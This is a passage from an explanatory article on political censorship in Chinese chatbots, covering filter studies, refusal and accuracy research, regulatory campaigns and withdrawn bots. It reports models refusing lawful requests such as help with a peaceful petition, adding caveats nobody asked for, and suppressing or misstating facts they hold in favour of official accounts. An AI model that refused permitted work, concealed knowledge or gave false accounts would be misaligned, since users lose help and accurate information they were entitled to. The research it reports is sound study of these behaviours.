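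This is over-blocking even by Chinese standards. No rule forbids naming President Xi, whose name is in Chinese newspapers every day, and the national standard requires chatbots to answer questions about the political system. Ablove and colleagues link the blocks to Xi's name appearing in the answer. A filter that reacts to the name cannot distinguish a plain fact from an insult or an invented scandal. A provider may well prefer to block harmless answers too, since one offensive sentence about Xi could harm it much more than many disappointed users would.

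### How much the companies decide

All five services operate under the same content rules, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many versions as Doubao. Baidu and ByteDance, Doubao's owner, were both among the first companies to receive official approval for a chatbot, in August 2023. The law therefore gives companies a lot of discretion in practice, and the regulator has tolerated large differences in how they use it.

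These figures exclude refusals by the models themselves, but such refusals explain little of the gap. Ablove and colleagues counted only 11 by Doubao's model. They did not systematically study evasive or slanted answers, which could explain more of the gap.

Doubao may also have had less to block because its sources were already censored. It used an average of six links per question, compared with about 24 for Baidu-Chat, and 22% of its search results came from Toutiao, ByteDance's own news platform. Censorship on older platforms can affect training similarly. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) argue in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* that a model trained on what remains after deletions and self-censorship may be less likely to reflect prohibited views. But censored sources cannot fully explain why Doubao blocked less, because Baidu-Chat took 45% of its results from Baidu's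 own sites and still blocked the most.

The companies also intervened at different stages. Doubao and Qwen mostly blocked a limited set of questions at the input and let the model answer the rest. Baidu-Chat accepted almost every question and then blocked many of the answers. Blocking answers can catch a forbidden statement in reply to an innocent question, but it wastes the computing power used to generate the answer and annoys users who have started to read it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Baidu's caution was its own decision or a response to official advice, because its contact with officials is not public.

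### Later measurements

These figures describe one week in March 2025, and all five services have changed since. Baidu-Chat, for example, began offering DeepSeek's models alongside its own. Later tests are narrower and use different questions, so they cannot show whether blocking has increased. They do confirm that the filters are still in use.

DeepSeek still deletes answers in front of the user. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it began to describe the Tiananmen massacre and then replaced the text with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) reports that researchers saw the same message on November 17, 2026, after asking in Spanish whether Weibo, a Chinese social network, and other platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise them. In its notes, it had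 written that the CAC's internet clean-up campaigns target "extreme feminism". The CAC had announced this in January 2025, so the filter removed an accurate account of the regulator's own policy. In this small test, which put six questions to nine models in two languages on a single night, text disappeared only twice.

Several studies in 2026 examined the APIs through which other companies' programs use Chinese models. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on factual claims critical of China. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 such prompts to Kimi K3, not counting any refusals by the model itself.

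Blocks are much rarer with everyday material. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put questions about company reports to eight models from Chinese providers and recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts (0.08%). Three DeepSeek models accounted for 15 of these, each refusing the same five questions about the state-owned liquor company Kweichow Moutai. The questions were about topics such as revenue, but the company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Z.ai's GLM 5 refused questions about the American fashion company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions that protests in Hong Kong disrupted business.

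Kimi K2.6 refused another 20 questions when the researchers used Moonshot's own API, including six about Nintendo with no apparent political content. It answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through an intermediary, so the refusals came from a filter on Moonshot's API and not from the model. However, Quelle and colleagues still encountered Moonshot's filter when they used an intermediary.

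Even if a filter is rarely triggered, a single passage can block a long document. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, gave models up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from randomly selected Wikipedia articles at once. Three of them triggered Moonshot's filter: one on a class of Taiwanese frigates, one on Luo Longji, an intellectual whom the Communist Party purged in the 1950s, and one on Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist. The paragraph on Cheng also triggered the filter for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, though possibly because it also mentions prostitution. Each filter rejected the entire request without indicating which paragraph was responsible.

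If three in 1,024 paragraphs trigger a filter, the chance that a request with *n* random paragraphs contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 3/1,024)^*n*,

which is about 25% for 100 paragraphs and 77% for 500. Moonshot's filter was not fully consistent either. It rejected the same request ten times in a row after letting it through twice, so the steadiness of the input blocks in 2025 does not hold for every Chinese service today.

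Developers are also trying to replace word lists with models that classify text by its meaning. *CHILLGuard* (2026), from Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities, presents a filter model that sorts content into 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. On the developers' own test, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly flagged texts, was 16% higher than that of a strict filter model based on Qwen. Such a filter could in principle let a chatbot name China's president and still block insults, but only if its provider accepts the risk of occasional mistakes.

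## What Chinese chatbots refuse, avoid or misstate

Even when no filter intervenes, a Chinese model may refuse a political question, avoid it or answer it falsely. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how often this happens by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. Some questions concerned events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media. Others came from Human Rights Watch reports or the subjects of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Nearly every model received all the questions in 100 separate conversations.

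In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models (versions of GPT and Llama 2) refused more than 2.8%. Even excluding refusals, the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average.

The two groups differed less clearly in accuracy. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed only about 8% of the time, within the GPT range. BaiChuan may have done well partly because it refused many questions it might otherwise have got wrong.

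Some inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Other answers omitted central facts, such as one on internet censorship that praised the government for creating a "clean space" online but never mentioned the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Models also made things up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese custody in 2017, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

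Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions about subjects that people in China can look up on Baidu's censored search engine. Some refusals had no obvious political reason. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

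Seven of the nine models in this study date from 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products. Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in short replies, so an evasive reply without such a phrase counted as an answer. Filters in the APIs they used may have caused some of the refusals.

### The same request in China, abroad and in invented towns

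Chinese and American models are subject to different rules, but they also differ in their training text, their size and their developers' habits. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each model's responses to requests that differed in only one feature. They tested much newer models: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 from China, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older GPT-4o from the United States. They also tested two small open-weight models, one from each country.

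In one of Liu and colleagues' requests, an ordinary citizen asks for help organising a peaceful, lawful petition. The request has three versions, which differ only in the name of the government and in whether the places named are Canadian cities, Chinese cities or invented towns. Kimi responded to the Canadian version with a practical plan. It gave no plan for the Chinese version, but said that citizens in China may express their opinions in accordance with the law and pointed to official channels. The researchers counted this reply as a refusal because it contained no help.

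The requests varied in two other features in the same way. The user wanted either to organise other people or only to write down a personal opinion, and either supported or opposed a government policy. The policies covered 18 topics, from the minimum wage to rules for online speech. The organising was all peaceful and included protests, boycotts and strikes. Each model received 216 political requests and another 12 about non-political activities, such as a charity book drive.

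The table shows the share of political requests that the models refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in invented towns | Opinion only | Organising others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 32.6% | 59.7% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 48.6% |

All four Chinese models refused requests far more often when the place was in China, by margins ranging from 38 percentage points for Doubao to 79 for DeepSeek. Doubao's margin was the smallest because it also refused 61% of the requests set abroad, while the other three refused 11% to 13%. Doubao therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the group's refusals abroad. The models treated invented towns much like foreign cities, so they were not simply reacting to place names.

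American models showed a weaker form of the same tendency, refusing more than a fifth of the requests set in China but almost none of those set elsewhere. Liu and colleagues did not test why. The models may have treated political organising in China as dangerous for the user, but this is a guess.

The comparison between opinion and organising comes from research on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together. If chatbots follow this pattern, they should refuse to help with rallies even when the rallies support the government. On average, the Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests for help with organising in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests for a pro-government opinion piece. When the requests opposed the government, they refused 65.7% of those for organising and 41.7% of those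 for an opinion piece.

The effect varied widely between companies. Doubao refused organising requests 49 points more often than opinion requests, Qwen 42 points and Kimi 19 points, while DeepSeek refused them slightly less often. Some of the effect may be unrelated to politics, since organising raised refusals by 8 points even for activities like the book drive. Liu and colleagues estimated that the effect was 19 points larger for political requests. One test supported this difference (p = 0.037), but another, which accounted for there being only four models, did not (p = 0.26). The effect of naming a Chinese place is much better established.

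The models were also stricter than the social media censors about criticism. They refused 42% of the requests for help with expressing it, although these involved no organising. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the critical opinion pieces as not mobilising anyone. Doubao refused even to classify most requests about political organising in China.

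Liu and colleagues point out that a government can learn about corruption or local grievances from public criticism, but a company gets no such benefit to offset the risk of penalties.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had almost the same effect as in English (about 29 points, compared with 27). The effect of the place was much smaller, at about 18 points compared with 62 in English. One reason is that deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. If deflections count as refusals, the effect of the place in Chinese rises to 32 points, still only about half the effect in English.

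People checked the AI reviewers' coding on a sample of 480 replies and found a similar gap, with 77% of requests set in China refused and 22% of those set abroad. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around by rewording requests.

### Telling censorship from general caution

A model that refuses many political requests may be cautious about anything that looks risky. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing Chinese and American models on requests that most developers would want a model to refuse. Half were political, such as help with rigging an election or censoring the press, and half were non-political but about equally harmful, such as help with hacking.

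The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models 64.7%. On the non-political ones, the rates were 100% and 94.3%. The gap between the two groups was therefore larger for political requests by

(88.8 − 64.7) − (100.0 − 94.3) = 18.4 points.

With only eight models, the difference could easily be chance. Of the 70 ways to split the models into two labelled groups of four, about a quarter produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). The difference also disappears without two permissive American models, Gemini and GPT-4o, which refused only 20.7% and 60.3% of the political requests. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7%, more than DeepSeek's 79.3%. The experiment therefore does not show that Chinese models are especially strict about politics as a whole, but the results for requests set in China are clear.

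Quelle and colleagues found a similar focus on China in their test of social media posts. They gave the models the 50 factual claims critical of China, such as claims about the mass detention of Uyghurs, and 50 ordinary political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. A generally cautious model should hesitate over both sets. The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post that did not weaken the claim. The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.

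| Model | Ordinary political facts | Claims critical of China | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | −78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | −64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | −55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | −18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 55% | −15 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | −7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | +14 |

Claude Haiku was cautious and often weakened even harmless posts by adding unrequested advice on journalism ethics. DeepSeek and Kimi readily wrote about ordinary politics and balked mainly at criticism of China. The filter on Moonshot's API explains only part of Kimi's result. Even if Kimi had written all 55 posts that the filter blocked, its rate would have been about 52%, still far below 88%.

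The test has no set of facts critical of other governments, so it cannot fully separate reluctance to criticise China from reluctance to criticise anyone. As a rough comparison, the American models' rates fell by at most 18 points, so a general reluctance to write critical posts probably explains only a small part of the drops for DeepSeek and Kimi. Z.ai's GLM 5.2, also a Chinese model, wrote nearly all the critical posts it was asked for. Z.ai may rely more on the filters around its own service, which a test through an intermediary can miss.

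*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a broader but shallower test of 46 models from 28 developers, each given 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party and 32 comparable questions on other subjects. Models that refused specifically on Chinese politics were concentrated among those from Chinese companies. The Chinese models refused even a plain factual question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. Microsoft's Phi-4, by contrast, refused more as the wording became more extreme, as expected of a model trained to avoid harm.

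### Answers that drop the subject or adopt the official version

Many of the most misleading answers contain no refusal. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether the answer omits something in the reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports this check for 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese articles. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked the model in Chinese to comment on each topic.

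The chatbot returned an error message or an empty reply for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), its reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. This happened most often with the legal system, politics and history, and never with technology, the environment or 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. Some of the 72 answers may have been polite refusals, because refusals that did not repeat the topic were also counted. The method missed any answer that named the topic once and then avoided it.

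Qiu and colleagues also looked for smaller omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. On 52 topics about specific events, V3 used the word "transparency" and R1 did not. On broader topics, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did. Both words are common in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This is weaker evidence of censorship, because V3 has its own style and R1's answers also lacked harmless words such as "dimension" and "core".

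A chatbot can also address a subject but give the government's account of it. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation" and described the camps as vocational training centres. Ernie said forces hostile to China had invented the reports. When the testers asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, it gave nearly identical replies that described China's courts as independent and never named her.

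DeepSeek handled recent news similarly. Asked about a July 2025 scandal in China over food that had given hundreds of children lead poisoning, it replied that the government was already investigating. It gave only vague answers to follow-up questions about who was responsible. Reporters Without Borders, a group that campaigns for press freedom, reported these cases but gave no rates, so they do not show how common such answers are.

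For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers to a small set of sensitive questions, 32 from each of four models. Qwen presented the subject in the Party's terms in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek in 78%. DeepSeek also made factual errors in 34% of its answers.

The same thing happens when users ask about pictures. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine small open-weight models about 200 images on politically sensitive subjects, in Chinese and English. Seven were Chinese, one was Meta's Llama and one came from Mistral. An AI judge decided whether each of the 21,708 replies promoted the Chinese government's account. In one reply that did, a model described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade" that conveyed national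 pride. In another, a model called the flag of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, "a flag of Taiwan Province".

The Chinese models promoted the official account in 12.9% of replies, and the two models from outside China did so in 4.0%. A second AI judge found a smaller difference, and with only two models from outside China, the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. The true rates are probably higher for both groups, because in a sample of 200 replies, the main judge missed more than half of those that at least two of three human experts considered aligned with the government.

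The form of the question greatly affected the replies. When the researchers named a subject in writing and showed no picture, 36.5% of replies promoted the official account and 25.0% were refusals. When they showed a picture of the same subject without naming it, the official account appeared in 9.8% of replies. A model that fails to recognise a dissident's face will give a harmless description, such as "a man in glasses", so the lower figure does not show that pictures make replies more truthful.

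Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Qwen image models.

| Model | Release | Refused | Promoted the official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The newest model refused about half as often as the oldest but promoted the official account seven times as often. Yang and colleagues describe this as a move from visible to invisible censorship. Unlike a refusal, a fluent answer doesn't alert users that something is missing, so they may not know to look elsewhere.

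It is less certain that Alibaba changed its policy. A newer model may simply recognise more of the people and events in the pictures, and so repeat more often an official account that the older one had also learned. The typical answer also grew from about 200 characters to 800, leaving more room for political remarks. The models differ in size, the newest also has a different design, and four generations are too few for a statistically significant trend (p = 0.083).

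### Does regulation cause the difference?

Chinese rules require providers to prevent certain political answers, so regulation is an obvious explanation for why Chinese chatbots refuse, avoid or misstate some topics. But the models could also have learned the official view from their training text, or their developers could be more cautious in general. These causes can work together, and the studies can only narrow down how much each contributes.

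General caution is the weakest explanation. It cannot explain why a model would help with a petition in Canada but not with the same petition in China, or why one would write posts about the Olympics but not about Uyghurs. Yang and colleagues found the same selectivity with images. Chinese models promoted the official account 12.5 points more often than the other models on sensitive images, but only 3.2 points more often on less sensitive ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao. Caution does matter for individual products such as Doubao, which refused many requests set abroad.

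Training text is harder to rule out as a cause. Every model in the image study promoted the official account more often when the question was in Chinese. This included the two foreign models, one American and one French, whose combined rate rose from 1.6% to 6.4%. China's filing rules are unlikely to explain that rise. Chinese-language training text, which censorship and state media have shaped for decades, is a more likely source. The odds of such an answer rose by a similar factor in Chinese and foreign models with the switch to Chinese.

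Pan and Xu used the comparison between languages to argue the opposite. They reasoned that if Chinese text were the main cause of refusals, a model would refuse much less in English, but the Chinese models refused only a little less. Liu and colleagues' results also fit poorly with an explanation based only on Chinese text, since the effect of naming a Chinese place was more than three times as large in English as in Chinese. The two arguments are compatible if training text mainly affects how a model describes events, while post-training determines what it refuses.

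The evidence on language is mixed. Reporters Without Borders got almost identical replies in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found some Chinese models more aligned with Beijing in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese but only one in English, though for Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 the difference was a single question. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers and required them to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, so a neutral answer could fail. The Chinese questions were also in traditional characters, which may have led the models towards Taiwanese sources.

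Missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation either. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. The paper concludes that the models had learned the facts and that training taught them to suppress this knowledge. The correct answers establish that the models contain the information, but training to suppress it is not the only possible explanation for the false ones. A model might also alternate between the official version and the accurate one if its training data included the first many times and the second only occasionally.

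Release dates offer some evidence that regulation plays a role. Of the four Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study, only ChatGLM was released before the Interim Measures of August 2023, and the other three refused at least three times as often. Pan and Xu do not treat this as proof, because ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which may have made its developers less restrictive. With only one early model, the comparison cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of ChatGLM's academic origins.

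Official statements are more direct evidence that the regulator changes what companies do. During a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that companies such as 360 were blocking politically sensitive content more accurately. This confirms that companies respond to official pressure in at least some of their products, but it does not show that such pressure explains the percentages in any of these studies.

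Like the filters, the models differ widely under the same rules. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 differed greatly on posts critical of China, and even one company's models can differ. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1, another DeepSeek model, had censored, and V3 censored only about 13% of them. Choosing prompts that R1 had censored exaggerates the difference, but the two models came out within weeks of each other under the same rules. Decisions about training must therefore account for part of what users see.

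None of these studies proves that regulation is the cause, as Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues each acknowledge about their own work. Researchers cannot assign developers to countries at random, and every Chinese model differs from its American rivals in several ways. Changing one word in a request shows what a model reacts to, but not who trained it to react that way or why. Stronger evidence would come from testing the same model before and after its filing, or from comparing a company's version for China with an otherwise identical version for other countries. The training instructions and the companies' correspondence with regulators could reveal more about the cause, but neither is public.

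## Chatbots withdrawn or corrected in China

Several Chinese chatbots disappeared or were changed within days of giving a particular answer. The answer that prompted the change is usually known, but it is often unclear whether the company acted on its own initiative or on an official order.

### BabyQ, XiaoBing and ChatYuan

By early August 2017, Tencent had removed two chatbots from QQ, its messaging app with more than 800 million users. Turing Robot, a company in Beijing, developed BabyQ, and Microsoft developed XiaoBing. When a user asked BabyQ whether it loved the Communist Party, it replied "no". XiaoBing told users that its dream was to go to America. Users posted the answers online. The Reuters article *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (Li and Jourdan, 2017) also describes a screenshot in which a bot called the political system corrupt and useless,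 but Reuters could not verify it.

Tencent said both bots were offline for "adjustments" but declined to give reasons, and the internet regulator did not comment. An official order is possible, but nobody has documented one. This Week in Asia's *My China Dream is moving to the United States*, published by the South China Morning Post, also left open whether Tencent had censored itself. A representative of Turing Robot told the reporter that the company had blocked political questions since it launched its chatbots because of its own "concerns", without instructions from the government. Its list of sensitive words had more than 100,000 entries, ten times the minimum in today's national standard, but BabyQ was still taken offline.

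Both bots remained available elsewhere. When Reuters tested BabyQ on Turing Robot's website that week, the bot suggested changing the topic whenever it was asked about the Party, and it deflected questions about Taiwan and Liu Xiaobo. A version of XiaoBing on WeChat replied that it was too young to understand Chinese politics. Li and Jourdan took BabyQ's replies as a sign of retraining, but they had no earlier test of the same version, so some of the deflections may predate the scandal. Their report was published too early to show whether either bot returned to QQ.

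ChatYuan, a Hangzhou company's chatbot, went online on February 3, 2023, and stayed online for six days, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023). Users had shared screenshots of its answers. In one, it listed a lack of investment, a housing bubble and pollution among China's economic problems and said there was no room for optimism. In another, it called Russia's military action in Ukraine a war of aggression, according to Taiwan News. China's government censors criticism of the economy and has avoided openly taking sides in the war.

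The stated reason for the suspension was a "violation of relevant regulations", which could refer to either an order from a regulator or a decision by the platform that carried the service. The screenshots probably caused the suspension, though this is an inference from the timing. Taiwan News cited a Hong Kong report that ChatYuan was expected to return.

ChatYuan also had a keyword filter. According to Global Voices, China Digital Times asked the chatbot's opinion of Xi Jinping and was told that the question contained forbidden terms. A filter like this would not stop a question about the economy that contained none of those terms.

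### Closures and complaints in 2023

Later in February 2023, Chinese and foreign media reported that the authorities had ordered local apps and websites to stop offering access to ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *China’s ChatGPT Stock Frenzy Cools Amid Reported Regulatory Ban* (2023) noted that some of these stories soon disappeared. The South China Morning Post checked several WeChat accounts that had offered access and found that some no longer worked. Two operators had moved their users to new accounts, which were still running. These services got into trouble for connecting people to a foreign model, apparently not for any particular answer it gave.

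Ablove and colleagues write that in July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered "Lingxiang Zhiwen AI" and "Chongqing Sentinel Expansion Fans" to stop operating because they did not meet the legal requirements for generative AI. The evidence is weak, since the only source Ablove and colleagues give is a list of penalty cases on Sohu, a Chinese web portal. They do not report what answers either service had given or whether it resumed operating. The Interim Measures did not take effect until August 15, so an order in July must have relied on older rules, unless the date is wrong.

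On August 1, 2023, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese App Store. It told developers that it was acting on orders from the Chinese government (TechNode, 2023). According to the South China Morning Post, Apple also urged them to comply with rules on synthetic content that had been in force since January and to obtain a licence from the industry ministry. The removed apps included Spark, a chatbot that the Chinese company iFlytek had launched with much publicity on June 29 (9to5Mac, 2023). Apple removed the apps all at once, two weeks before China's new generative AI rules took effect, probably because of their legal status rather than anything a particular chatbot had said.

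In October 2023, social media users accused an iFlytek learning device for students of generating an essay that criticised Mao, and shared photos of a complaint to the company's customer service, according to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*. Some parents said the device contained material that went against "mainstream values". iFlytek permanently removed the material. The reports mention no official order.

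On October 24, the day iFlytek presented version 3.0 of its Spark model, its shares fell by almost 10%, erasing more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in market value. Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model "Spark 3.0"* calls the scandal the most probable reason. However, Jiemian's *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news* points out that the company's net income for the first three quarters had also fallen by 76%, so the essay may explain only part of the loss. Even so, a company that sees this happen to a competitor has a reason to tighten its filters before any official contacts it.

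### Penalties under the new rules

Similar failures continued after the Interim Measures took effect. In August 2024, children's smartwatches and learning devices produced content that insulted the intelligence of Chinese people, slandered Mao and denied the Nanjing Massacre, the mass killing of Chinese people by Japanese troops in 1937 and 1938. The manufacturers, 360, Xiaomi and Little Genius, blamed other companies' data or unofficial software. They removed the content and promised better moderation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Children's AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024), an entry in an incident database with AI-generated summaries.

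Local regulators also began to publish penalties, mostly against little-known companies. In the first half of 2024, Chongqing's regulators penalised three providers for offering generative AI illegally and one for spreading illegal content, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024). Tech Edition names a Chongqing studio with more than ten websites that had offered ChatGPT without a safety assessment. Officials summoned its representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately, and this order is on record, unlike in the cases of BabyQ and ChatYuan.

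In the second quarter of 2025, Guangdong's regulator removed an AI app that had produced vulgar text and audio. Inspectors visited the company and found its content review inadequate, according to MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025). MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reported that Chongqing's regulator announced penalties that December against a platform whose chat function had generated "prohibited material". The term could cover anything from pornography to a remark about Xi, so it is hard to tell from these cases which political answers lead to penalties.

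A Shanghai court sentenced the developers of Alien Chat, a chatbot app, to prison for deliberately changing the instructions to its model so that it would produce obscene content for paying users, according to the OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026). The developers had not trained a new model, but the court held that their changes had directly enabled the illegal output.

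### The 2026 campaign

On April 28, 2026, the CAC announced action against the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina AI, and the chatbot app Maoxiang for failing to label AI-generated content. TechNode (2026) reported that the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules, and told local regulators to act quickly. The action against Maoxiang, the only chatbot of the three, concerned labelling, so it is not evidence that officials objected to the chatbot's answers.

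Two days later, the CAC announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included disinformation, harm to minors and distorted versions of literary classics, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Officials would also check whether large models had been filed or registered and how their providers reviewed content.

The first phase focused on providers that lacked filings or labels or had weak filters, and on people who plant misleading material in training data. The second dealt mainly with uses of AI such as spreading false information or impersonating others. The CAC published separate totals for each phase.

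| Action | First phase (reported July 6) | Second phase (reported September 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products acted against | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| AI goods withdrawn from sale | Over 1,300 | No figure |
| Open-source data sets removed | 9 | No figure |

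The 5.61 million items must belong to the second phase alone, because the first phase had already removed more than that. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) presents them as the result of the whole campaign. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives separate figures for the two phases.

None of these totals is a count of chatbots. Most of the items and accounts probably belong to people who posted AI-generated material on social networks and video sites. The CAC's examples include accounts that used face and voice swapping to imitate public figures. The websites and apps are more relevant, but they are also a mixture. Some of those penalised in the second phase hosted AI agents, and the sexual or otherwise harmful material was sometimes in the dialogue the agent generated and sometimes in its cover picture or profile, which are not chatbot answers.

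The public register listed 2,200 services at the end of October 2026, less than a sixth of the 14,000 products that officials acted against in the first phase. Most of those products must therefore have been something else, such as unregistered apps, websites or individual agents, and some of these were presumably chatbots.

Official action against the leading chatbots took the form of corrections. According to the CAC, Doubao, Qwen, Ernie and Tencent's Yuanbao reviewed their training material more strictly, restricted prohibited output and improved their labels. In its July statement, the CAC reported that Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking and its matching of known illegal content, and that DeepSeek had added software to look for manipulated samples while collecting and preparing training data. It also reported that MiniMax had blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software,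 and that Huawei had begun to check filings and labels before admitting apps to its store.

These descriptions come from a regulator reporting on the success of its own campaign. It published no examples of questions that the chatbots now answer differently, and no error rates from before and after the campaign. The companies may well have made all these changes, but their effect on users is unknown.

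### Rarer or less visible?

BabyQ and ChatYuan apparently went offline over political answers, but no leading chatbot did so in the cases documented since the filing rules took effect. Checks before launch are a plausible reason, since they make such answers less likely to reach the public. In July 2023, *China's slow AI roll-out points to its tech sector's new regulatory reality* (Ye, 2023) counted close to 80 Chinese AI models and reported that no Chinese chatbot was open to the general public. This was slightly exaggerated, since iFlytek's Spark app was already available, but the largest companies were still waiting for approval. When Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on August 31, the news agency AFP found that it already gave official answers on taboo subjects and sometimes refused to respond (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

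Withdrawals may be as common as before but go unreported. Even news stories about official orders can disappear, as some did in February 2023. Underreporting is largely the explanation for small services. Officials acted against thousands of AI products in 2026 but named very few, so closures of obscure chatbots may well have become more frequent.

Underreporting is a much less convincing explanation for the leading chatbots. China has 602 million users of generative AI (China Daily, 2026), and foreign journalists follow the biggest services closely. When ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion chatbots in August 2026 to comply with new rules on emotional manipulation, users' distress made international news (OECD, *Chinese AI Companions Shut Down, Users Experience Emotional Distress*, 2026). Large companies thus still withdraw chatbots openly, though these closures followed new rules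 rather than one bad answer. If Doubao or Qwen had gone offline over a remark about the Party, people would probably have noticed. The decline in such withdrawals is therefore likely to be real, but there were too few cases before the filing rules to establish a firm trend.

Outsiders can detect a correction to a chatbot only if they happened to ask it the same question before and after the change. A provider can change a filter or a system prompt without interrupting the service, and it has to report illegal content only to the authorities. In its July statement, for instance, the CAC credits Z.ai with a new review model for conversations in which the user's intention changes over several messages. Some of these conversations had presumably got past the old filter, but the CAC does not mention what Z.ai's chatbot said in them.

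## How Chinese political controls reach chatbots abroad

China's chatbot rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, but Chinese political controls can affect chatbots elsewhere in two ways. Companies abroad build products on Chinese open-weight models, which keep the behavior they learned in training. Western developers also train their own models on web text, and some of that text repeats material that the Chinese state wrote or selected.

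### Chinese open-weight models outside China

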